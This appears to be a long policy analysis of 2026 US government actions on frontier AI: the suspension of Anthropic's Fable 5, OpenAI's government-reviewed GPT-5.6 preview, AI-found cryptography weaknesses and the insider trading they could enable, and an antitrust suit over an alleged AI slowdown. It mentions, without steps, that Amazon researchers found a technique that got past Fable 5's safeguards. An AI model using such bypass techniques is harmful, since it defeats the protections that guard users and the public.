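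The administration blames Anthropic. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said officials had asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Nolan (2026) also relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

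The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company, while the Anthropic source described a sudden ultimatum at lunchtime.

Anthropic has the stronger technical argument. If weaker models already on sale can do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 doesn't take the technique away from attackers. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was disproportionate. Anthropic had given her the report, so she wasn't a wholly independent reviewer, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Officials could reasonably have answered that a trick that unlocks harmless tasks in a very capable model might, with more work, unlock harmful ones, but they haven't published any analysis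 along those lines.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, when members asked who had done the evaluation. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested the original and improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it's hard to see how CAISI's work could have justified the directive.

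### Amazon's mixed interests

Amazon has said little. A spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks, and that the company doesn't share the details. This statement is consistent with a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but doesn't confirm it.

Amazon had several commercial relationships with Anthropic at once:

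- As an investor, it had put in at least $13 billion since 2023, by Herrera and Nolan's count. Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, according to Fortune (2026).
- As a supplier, it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service.
- As a competitor, it develops and sells AI models of its own.
- As a security partner, it had been among the first companies to get Anthropic's earlier Mythos model.

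Sabotage is an unlikely explanation, because Amazon stood to lose more from a fall in Anthropic's value than it could gain by selling a few more of its own models for three weeks. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking capabilities of every developer's frontier models. Officials turned that general concern into action against a single company.

A competitor without a stake in Anthropic would have had much more to gain from making the same call. It could test a new product on launch day, find a minor weakness and describe it to officials in the most alarming terms that were still accurate. US law broadly protects companies that lobby the government, even against a rival. The main defence against this tactic is therefore for officials to check a report before they act on it, and in Anthropic's case they took about a day.

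### How using a chatbot became an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which surveyed AI developers under the Biden order, acted through an "is informed" letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS use these letters to notify a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule, according to Lawfare. Just Security reports that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler told the committee that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter to Anthropic and didn't need to.

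A customer in Ohio who asks Fable 5 a question isn't obviously exporting anything. The government relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as sending it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises several objections to applying this rule to Fable 5:

- Users don't receive the technology. They send a prompt and get an answer, without seeing the model's weights or code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology isn't a release of it.
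- Commerce could reply that access lets foreign laboratories copy a model through distillation. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the original.
- Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet its letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere.

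According to Lawfare, the government had at least a plausible legal framework, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

The directive took the models off the market even though its legality was doubtful. Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and a court case could easily have outlasted the model's commercial life. The June order's ban on mandatory licensing didn't cover export controls.

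### The terms of Fable 5's return

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service had to wait a little longer.

According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. The letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right of appeal.

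The same day, Anthropic also promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. No law requires this, but Anthropic isn't in a strong position to withdraw the offer, because it has just had its best model switched off and knows that Commerce could do it again.

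The settlement also made the product slightly worse. Anthropic trained a new filter that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon found. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8.

### GPT-5.6 and its 20 approved customers

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch, and Altman met White House staff in early June. These talks began before the action against Anthropic, according to an Axios source. On 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch.

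The limited preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the launch but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer. The company's own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI described the process to Roytburg and Nolan (*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026) as sharing names and getting feedback. Altman was blunter in public, saying, "I don't like the government picking winners and losers for access to AI."

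CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Axios also quoted a White House official who denied this, saying that no such permission "is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

Both descriptions can be literally true. No law required OpenAI to get approval, so officials had no formal permission to give. But OpenAI first released the model to a list of customers that officials had reviewed, and opened it to everyone only after the government had tested it.

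### Why OpenAI agreed

OpenAI said it complied because doing so was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", and that it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. It was also helping the administration design the early-access programme, so it had a reason to stay on good terms with officials.

The action against Anthropic must have influenced OpenAI's decision too. When Altman spoke to Lutnick, Anthropic's models had been offline for 12 days because of a letter Lutnick had signed, and nobody knew when they would return. OpenAI might have expected a similar letter to keep GPT-5.6 off the market for 60 days (an invented figure), and compliance to keep it off for 13. Refusing would then be the worse choice if OpenAI thought its chance of getting the letter was above about 22%. It would also have lost its 20 preview customers during a suspension.

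Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July, when a congressman asked him how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the route in the June order. OpenAI's cooperation was therefore formally voluntary, but it would have been hard to refuse.

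### What a 13-day delay is worth

From 26 June to 9 July is 13 days. If OpenAI expected GPT-5.6 to stay ahead of competing models for 90 days, the delay used up about 14% of that lead. At an assumed $10 million of extra profit for each day in front, it would have lost $130 million out of a possible $900 million. The share depends heavily on how long a lead lasts:

| Length of the lead | Share lost to a 13-day delay | Share lost to an 18-day suspension |
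|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 22% | 30% |
| 90 days | 14% | 20% |
| 180 days | 7% | 10% |

The right-hand column uses the 18 days between the directive against Anthropic and its withdrawal.

The request probably set OpenAI back by 13 days at most. The company had expected some kind of staggered launch anyway, it used the preview to keep testing its safeguards, and the preview customers could already use the model. The earlier month of talks with officials may have added almost no delay, since OpenAI was still preparing the release.

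The timing of a competitor's release can matter as much as the length of a delay. Early testers found GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, comparable to Fable 5, though at least one preferred Fable 5 for most tasks, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, it would have had five days on the market while Fable 5 was unavailable. Instead, Fable 5 returned eight days before most people could use GPT-5.6. The government's second intervention therefore partly offset the harm its first had done to Anthropic.

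Developers whose models fell below the government's threshold didn't have to wait to release them. An official told Axios in June that no other model on the market posed the same risk as Mythos, so the restrictions applied only to the most capable new models. This gave trailing developers, including Chinese companies outside the government's jurisdiction, some time to catch up.

### What customers did

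The most detailed figures on customers come from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study on a personal website. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to models from many companies. The table shows each company's share of the text that users sent to models, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes:

| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June |
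|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that the suspension reduced Anthropic's share by 3.1 percentage points and that the Chinese company Z.ai took most of that share with its new model, GLM-5.2. The figures don't support such a confident conclusion. MiniMax, which no government had restricted, lost 4.3 points over the same two weeks, and DeepSeek, Tencent and Google also lost share. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the directive, and a cheap new model would probably have won customers from all its competitors even if Fable 5 had stayed online.

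The starting point also exaggerates Anthropic's loss, because its share had just risen with the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic's share was down only 1.5 points from the week before the launch. Over the same period, total weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew from about 24 trillion tokens to 32 trillion, so Anthropic's own traffic rose from roughly 4.6 trillion to 5.6 trillion. Z.ai didn't start from zero either, since its older model was receiving about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the total, according to the study's daily figures.

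Traffic to Chinese models on OpenRouter was also rising over a longer period. It grew sevenfold between March and August as developers moved easier tasks to cheaper models, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. Fortune (2026) puts the cost of a million output tokens at $50 for Fable 5 and $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

Anthropic could still have lost revenue without losing any share of the traffic. Opus 4.8 costs $25 per million output tokens, so a customer who switched to it from Fable 5 and used the same amount would pay Anthropic half as much. OpenRouter's figures also exclude the subscriptions and direct contracts through which many customers use Anthropic's models.

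### Revenue, prices and contracts

Nobody has published a figure for the sales Anthropic lost. When the company prepared to sell shares to the public, it listed the suspension as a business risk and warned that similar government action could damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The consultancy Forrester thought the direct loss was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only about three days and few businesses had built it into their systems.

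A forecaster's estimates also suggest a small effect on sales. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares predictions made before and after the directive. The central forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The chance of a share sale by that month fell from about 88% to 78%. The pessimistic estimate of the company's market value dropped from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once Commerce lifted the controls. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than the June forecast. These are one forecaster's judgements, but they fit the view that the directive made Anthropic a riskier investment without taking away many customers.

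Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the following quarter, to about 45% over three months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to disappointing models, stronger competition, a possible summer lull and customers' dislike of Fable 5's data rules, and doesn't mention the suspension. The data rules are themselves a safety measure with a commercial downside. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, a policy it adopted before the directive.

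There were some signs of price competition once both models were on sale. On 26 June, OpenAI had announced a price of $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, 40% less than Fable 5, so it didn't use its competitor's absence to charge more. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 7 July and then charge for it separately. It postponed that change more than once, and by 12 July had moved it to 19 July. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, saw the latest extension as a response to GPT-5.6. Anthropic had said the limit was due to a shortage of computing power, so it may have extended access partly because supply improved. But if Willison is right, subscribers benefited from having both models available, and would have benefited sooner if the government hadn't held GPT-5.6 back.

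The suspension may have a more lasting effect on how businesses buy AI. Spencer Fane points out that many contracts don't provide for an 18-day suspension, which is longer than the outages that suppliers compensate with small credits but too short to let a customer cancel. The firm advises customers to negotiate terms for government shutdowns and to ask suppliers to show that they can switch to another model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that companies need to find every internal tool that might call a restricted model. Once a business has paid for these preparations, it can change suppliers more cheaply for any reason, including price. That should help new developers and make it harder for incumbents to keep customers.

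Foreign customers have another reason to look for alternatives to American AI. Politicians in France and Britain took the shutdown as proof that their countries depend too heavily on it. European developers such as Mistral could gain from this, although none appears in the OpenRouter table.

### Whether earlier disclosure would have saved Fable 5

According to a source close to Anthropic, the company told the US government about the planned launch several times, and the government did not object. In the weeks before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A law requiring notification, or even access, would have added little to what the company had already disclosed.

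Earlier access for Amazon might have helped more. Its researchers found the weakness within about two days of the launch, and Anthropic built and tested a fix in less than three weeks while also negotiating with the government. If Amazon had received the finished version of Fable 5, safeguards included, 30 days before the public did, there would probably have been time to find and fix the weakness without withdrawing the model from users. This is a good argument for letting trusted partners test a model's safeguards as well as use the model to repair their own software.

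But earlier testing would have dealt with only this weakness. Press reports said officials wanted safeguards nobody could get around, which no developer knows how to build. Someone would have found another minor flaw after the launch, and the government could have responded in the same way.

Anthropic's relations with the government were also poor for reasons unrelated to Fable 5's safeguards. In February, the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses. Officials had since approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, but Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released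 Fable 5. Telling officials about the extra customers earlier might have helped more than further testing.

The government and Anthropic also had no agreed way to judge how serious a weakness was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each weakness on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it and how easily they could find it. A technique that unlocks only what weaker models already offer would score low on the first measure, which would have given officials a reason to leave the model on sale while Anthropic fixed the weakness. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. These companies know the subject well, but they would also be setting a standard for their smaller competitors, so the government should consult those competitors before adopting the scale.

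### What OpenAI got for cooperating

Hardly anyone had built a product on GPT-5.6 when the government intervened, so its late launch did much less damage to OpenAI's customers than Anthropic's sudden withdrawal did to its own. Early disclosure worked in the sense that it let officials raise their concerns before the public depended on the model.

A month of previews didn't make the process predictable for OpenAI. The company still didn't know that it would have to launch with about 20 customers, and it had no published standard to meet or deadline to rely on. A week earlier, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) had published a letter asking the Commerce Department how the action against Anthropic would affect American competitiveness. The same question applies to informal requests, which are harder to challenge because a company that agrees to one has no order to take to court.

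OpenAI didn't name the customers in the preview in its announcement or explain how it and the government had chosen them. A company left out would have struggled to find out whether OpenAI had never proposed it or an official had objected.

Officials' treatment of the two developers could also discourage disclosure. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the Fable 5 directive that developers might become less open with the government about their models. OpenAI's experience encourages disclosure only if a developer believes that officials would have found out about the model anyway. A developer that expects a short conversation with officials to end in a restricted launch has a reason to delay it as long as possible.

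## The cryptography findings of December 2026 and trading on unreleased results

Early disclosure mainly affected the two developers and their customers in June 2026, but in December it affected people with no connection to either company. Anthropic and OpenAI had privately told the US government that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. When part of this became public, Bitcoin lost about a quarter of its value within a week. No source shows that anyone traded on the findings before the public heard of them. But people in two governments and several companies knew something early, and of the trades they could have made, US law covers some better than others.

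### From a private report to a public warning

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on Saturday 5 December, the two companies say their researchers found the weaknesses separately "in recent months". The companies say they promptly told the government, then consulted it on what to disclose and when. They haven't named the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Neither company cites a law that required it to tell the government, so the report appears to have been voluntary.

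Officials may have wanted to limit the research as well as be informed about it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times story that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies weeks earlier to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA disputes such reports. If the NSA did ask, the request was formally voluntary but hard to refuse, six months after a letter from the Commerce Department had taken Fable 5 off the market.

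The public learned about the findings in stages:

- On the afternoon of Wednesday 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the notice, which calls the discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat". A separate statement by the NSA and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.
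- That night, eight technology companies backed the warning after private briefings, according to Sabin and Olson (2026), in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it*. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare, told readers on X to assume that the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography. These two methods protect most web traffic, and Bitcoin depends on the second.
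- On Thursday, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported.
- On Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the warning referred to their findings.

### Who knew before the public

| Who | What they knew | When |
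|---|---|---|
| Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses and how the models found them | In the months before December |
| US officials, including some at the NSA | At least that the weaknesses existed and were serious | Soon after the companies found them |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | That the discovery was new and valid | By 3 December, through classified channels |
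| Cloudflare and other large technology companies | Enough for Prince to call it "a big deal" | Before their statement on the night of 2 December |

Besides the two developers, Sabin and Olson list Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as signatories. Robinson, in *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption*, adds SpaceX. Nobody has said publicly how many people knew at each organisation, or whether every company got the same briefing.

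Early knowledge was useful to these companies even if nobody traded on it. On Thursday morning Cloudflare announced that it would finish its move to post-quantum cryptography in 2027 instead of 2029. A competitor without a briefing had to start planning from a public notice that named no algorithm. The size of this advantage depends on how long before Wednesday the briefings took place, which the companies haven't said.

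### The fall in Bitcoin

A Bitcoin owner approves a payment by signing it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The system is safe as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Some wallets hide the public key until the owner spends from them, but many don't. Geoffrey Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered estimates that about 2 million bitcoins are in wallets with exposed public keys, according to 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), which relays a CoinDesk report. At $44,600 each, those coins are worth about $89 billion.

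The prices below come from 凤凰网, Torpey's *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (2026), and CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*.

| Time | Price of one bitcoin |
|---|---|
| Wednesday night, shortly after Prince's posts | about $59,300 |
| Thursday morning, lowest point | about $50,900 |
| Late Thursday morning | above $54,000 |
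| Lowest point before the joint statement | about $41,400 |
| After the joint statement on Saturday | about $44,600 |

The fall therefore came before the joint statement, which raised Bitcoin's price. Bitcoin had lost that gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

The NSA's notice seems to have had little immediate effect. Otto (2026) had reported it in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* by mid-afternoon on Wednesday, yet Bitcoin was still above $59,000 that night. Operators of these systems already faced a deadline on 1 January, so some investors may have taken the notice for a routine reminder, which was harder to do with Prince's posts and the companies' statement.

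On Thursday stocks were flat and gold rose, as Causa Markets' *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026) points out, so general nervousness about the economy doesn't explain that day's fall. Several other things may have made it bigger:

- Many traders had borrowed to buy. Someone who puts up $10,000 to hold $100,000 of Bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price falls by 10%, and the exchange then sells the position, which pushes the price down further. By Thursday exchanges had forcibly closed more than $2 billion of such positions.
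- The investor Martin Shkreli spread a claim that OpenAI had found a way for ordinary computers to match quantum computers on the relevant mathematics. OpenAI's researchers denied it.
- Four wallets that had been inactive since about 2010 each moved 50 bitcoins on Thursday, which may have alarmed other holders.
- The market was already weak. Bitcoin had dropped below $56,000 in November during a slump in technology shares, according to White (2026), in *We have a lot of advisers*.

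The warnings probably started the fall in which cryptocurrencies lost roughly $200 billion in 24 hours, but that loss is a poor measure of what the findings were worth. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, blames an "information vacuum" that executives and influencers filled with alarming guesses. There is still no public evidence that the findings affect Bitcoin's signatures.

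### What US law forbids

US insider-trading law bans trading in securities, such as shares, on important non-public information when the trader breaches a duty of trust by doing so. An OpenAI researcher owes that duty to OpenAI, and an engineer at a briefed company owes it to that company. Passing the information to a friend who trades can also be illegal.

The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that insider trading law covers members of Congress, their staff and officials in the other branches, and that they owe a duty of trust over what they learn at work. It also requires senior officials to report most of their securities trades within 45 days.

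Bitcoin is a harder case because regulators treat it as a commodity, like wheat or oil. In 2010, Congress amended the Commodity Exchange Act to ban federal employees from using non-public information from their jobs for personal gain in futures, options or swaps. These are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a commodity's price. Lawyers call the ban the "Eddie Murphy rule", after the film *Trading Places*, in which two traders try to get a stolen crop report. The ban doesn't mention buying or selling the commodity itself.

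The law's reach therefore depends on what a person trades:

| Trade | Employee of a developer or briefed company | Federal official |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, including shares in a fund that holds Bitcoin | Insider-trading law | Insider-trading law, confirmed by the STOCK Act |
| Bitcoin futures | General anti-fraud rule for commodities | The same rule, plus the specific ban |
| Bitcoin itself | General anti-fraud rule, possibly wire-fraud law | General anti-fraud rule and government ethics rules |

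The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's (CFTC) anti-fraud rule covers people who misuse information they had a duty to keep confidential. Prosecutors have also used wire-fraud law in cryptocurrency cases. Ishan Wahi, a manager at the exchange Coinbase, pleaded guilty in 2023 after telling his brother and a friend which tokens Coinbase was about to list. But wire fraud requires the theft of property, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Blaszczak* that a health agency's unpublished payment plans weren't property. An unpublished discovery probably counts as a developer's property, but the NSA's plan to issue a warning might not. An official who sold Bitcoin before the warning could still lose their job for breaking ethics rules, but a criminal case would be less certain than one over Bitcoin futures.

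These laws also do not cover the organisation that makes the discovery. A farmer may sell wheat futures knowing that their own harvest is poor, because the information belongs to them. By the same reasoning, a developer could probably have sold Bitcoin after its own model found a weakness, unless it had promised the government not to. Nothing suggests that either company did this, but a disclosure law could prohibit such trades in one sentence.

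### Bets on AI releases

Prediction markets let people bet on whether a company will release a model by a certain date or which company will have the best model at the end of the month. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 30 cents, someone who knows the launch will happen in time can spend $3,000 on 10,000 contracts and make a $7,000 profit.

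A launch date may hardly move the share price of a company as large as Google, but it settles any bet on when the model will launch. Any regulator, tester or preview customer who learns the date before the public could therefore profit by betting on it. An official who can ask a developer to delay a launch, as officials did with GPT-5.6, could even decide who wins those bets.

The CFTC regulates Kalshi, an American exchange, and treats such contracts as swaps, so the ban on federal employees trading on nonpublic information and the general anti-fraud rule both apply. The law is harder to enforce against offshore sites that take cryptocurrency from anonymous accounts.

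In at least one documented case at an AI company, OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, Wired reported in February 2026. In government, the CFTC reached a settlement with a former Trump aide over trades on Kalshi, and two senators then asked the White House about its ethics safeguards, according to Basis Desk's *Warren, Merkley Press White House Over Kalshi Trading* (2026). Basis Desk's articles are AI-generated, so these details need checking against the settlement. Stephanie (2026) reported in *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is also watching these markets for insider trading, especially in contracts on company earnings.

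Suspicious timing is rarely enough to prove a case. TRACE International's *Questions Mount Over an Investigation of Oil Futures Trades* describes bets of more than $500 million on falling oil prices, placed shortly before President Trump announced on 23 March 2026 that he was postponing strikes on Iran's energy infrastructure. Investigators would still have to show that the traders knew about the announcement in advance, because they could simply have been lucky.

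### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to tell fewer people. If each recipient had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking in any week (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak over four weeks would be about 18% with 50 recipients and 86% with 500. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings, but have not said how many people have it.

Access logs make it easier to catch people who trade on unreleased results, though they don't stop anyone from trading. If an agency records who opened a file and when, investigators can compare trading records with a short list of names instead of starting with everyone who traded that week. Logs don't capture conversations, so an agency should also record who attended each briefing.

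A trading ban is more effective if it is permanent and broad. If an agency suddenly told its staff not to sell Bitcoin, it would reveal that bad news was coming. The Federal Reserve has barred its senior officials from holding any cryptocurrency since 2022, so it doesn't have to announce a new ban before each decision. Officials who test frontier models could accept similar limits on cryptocurrencies, shares in AI companies and bets on releases. Companies that receive early briefings could apply the same limits to the employees who attend.

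Simultaneous publication prevents some people from hearing official news before others. The US Department of Agriculture prepares its main crop reports in a locked area without outside communications, then releases them to everyone at a fixed time. In December the government and the companies instead released information piecemeal. Two official notices on the same day gave different impressions of the danger, an executive who had been privately briefed answered questions on social media that night, and the companies explained themselves three days later. One agreed statement on Wednesday would have left less room for rumours. Company results often come out while the market is closed, but this statement couldn't have, because people trade Bitcoin at all hours.

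### Warning defenders early and treating investors equally

Replacing cryptography takes far longer than publishing a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Publishing the full findings at once would treat every investor equally, but it would also give attackers a method they could use for years. Telling defenders first makes systems safer, but it also increases the number of people who know something that could move prices.

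The SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure stops listed companies from giving important information about themselves only to selected investors or analysts, but lets them share it with people who agree to keep it confidential. A developer could likewise brief security teams that had agreed in writing to keep the findings secret and not to trade. Most teams would need to know which systems to replace and how soon, but not how the attack works.

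This is harder with Bitcoin because no company runs it. Volunteers maintain its software in public, so investors would see any rush to replace its signatures and would learn of the danger at almost the same time as the volunteers.

Officials sometimes can't calm investors without also helping attackers. If they announced that a certain algorithm was safe, attackers could concentrate on the others. People have already tried to guess from the NSA's notice which algorithms are weak. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptography software for the programming language Go, inferred from it that the most common type of elliptic curve was probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Nadim Kobeissi, another cryptographer, objected that the NSA had dropped one such curve from its approved list years ago. An investor who read the notice as Valsorda did could legally have sold Bitcoin that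 afternoon.

When the two aims conflict, defenders should come first, because a broken payment system or hospital network would hurt far more people than an unfair trade. But that priority justifies withholding only the technical details. Officials could still have published one clear account of the danger on Wednesday and asked everyone they briefed not to trade or comment until it was out.

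## The 2026 antitrust lawsuit over an AI slowdown

A regulator that receives reports from several AI developers may want the developers to act on what it has learned, for example by jointly delaying their next models. Competitors that agree to such a delay can break antitrust law even if they mean well. On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down AI development. The lawsuit concerns what the companies said to each other and to the public, not what they told officials, but the same law limits what a regulator can safely arrange.

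### The alleged agreement

The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent all other paid subscribers in the United States, according to the Associated Press story by Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The case is called *Buist v. Anthropic*, and a federal court in northern California is hearing it. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, and Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describe the evidence in the complaint:

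- In July, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs say company representatives have met regularly since then.
- On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed "industry-wide coordination" to limit the rate of progress. Within about an hour Musk wrote, "Dario is right." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed too and committed his company to the plan's first step, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward.
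- On 14 September, Altman said AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".
- On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The case against SpaceXAI looks weaker than the others, because neither the July statement nor Lehane's confirmation involved it.

The complaint contains no leaked emails, witnesses or meeting minutes. The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also treat Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The request is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since a careful company would also ask before doing something that might be illegal. If courts gave it much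 weight, they would discourage companies from asking.

### What the subscribers say they lost

The plaintiffs complain that the price stayed the same while the product improved more slowly than it would have under competition. They call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Antitrust plaintiffs usually complain about a price increase.

Suppose a slowdown makes a $20-a-month subscription worth $1 a month less than it would otherwise have been. The subscriber loses $12 a year. If 10 million subscribers lost that much (an invented figure), the total would be $120 million. US antitrust law triples damages, to $360 million in this case, and each company in an illegal agreement can be liable for the whole amount.

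The plaintiffs would find it very hard to prove the $1, because they would have to show how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement, and progress in AI is too uneven for an easy comparison. They also concede that the agreement is too recent to have affected any product yet. Their request for an injunction is stronger for now, because a court can stop an illegal agreement that threatens to cause harm, whereas damages require an actual loss.

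In a related case, ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that it had weakened OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud service. The judge refused to send their claims to private arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The defendants in *Buist* may have a better argument for arbitration if their own subscription contracts require it.

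The companies had until mid-October to respond to the complaint. As of 3 October, none had done so, and the court had not decided whether the four subscribers could represent the others. It has scheduled its first case conference for 23 December.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The agreement doesn't have to be a signed contract. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court looked for "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it held that competitors don't break the law merely by behaving alike. Plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, or the judge will dismiss the case before they can demand internal documents.

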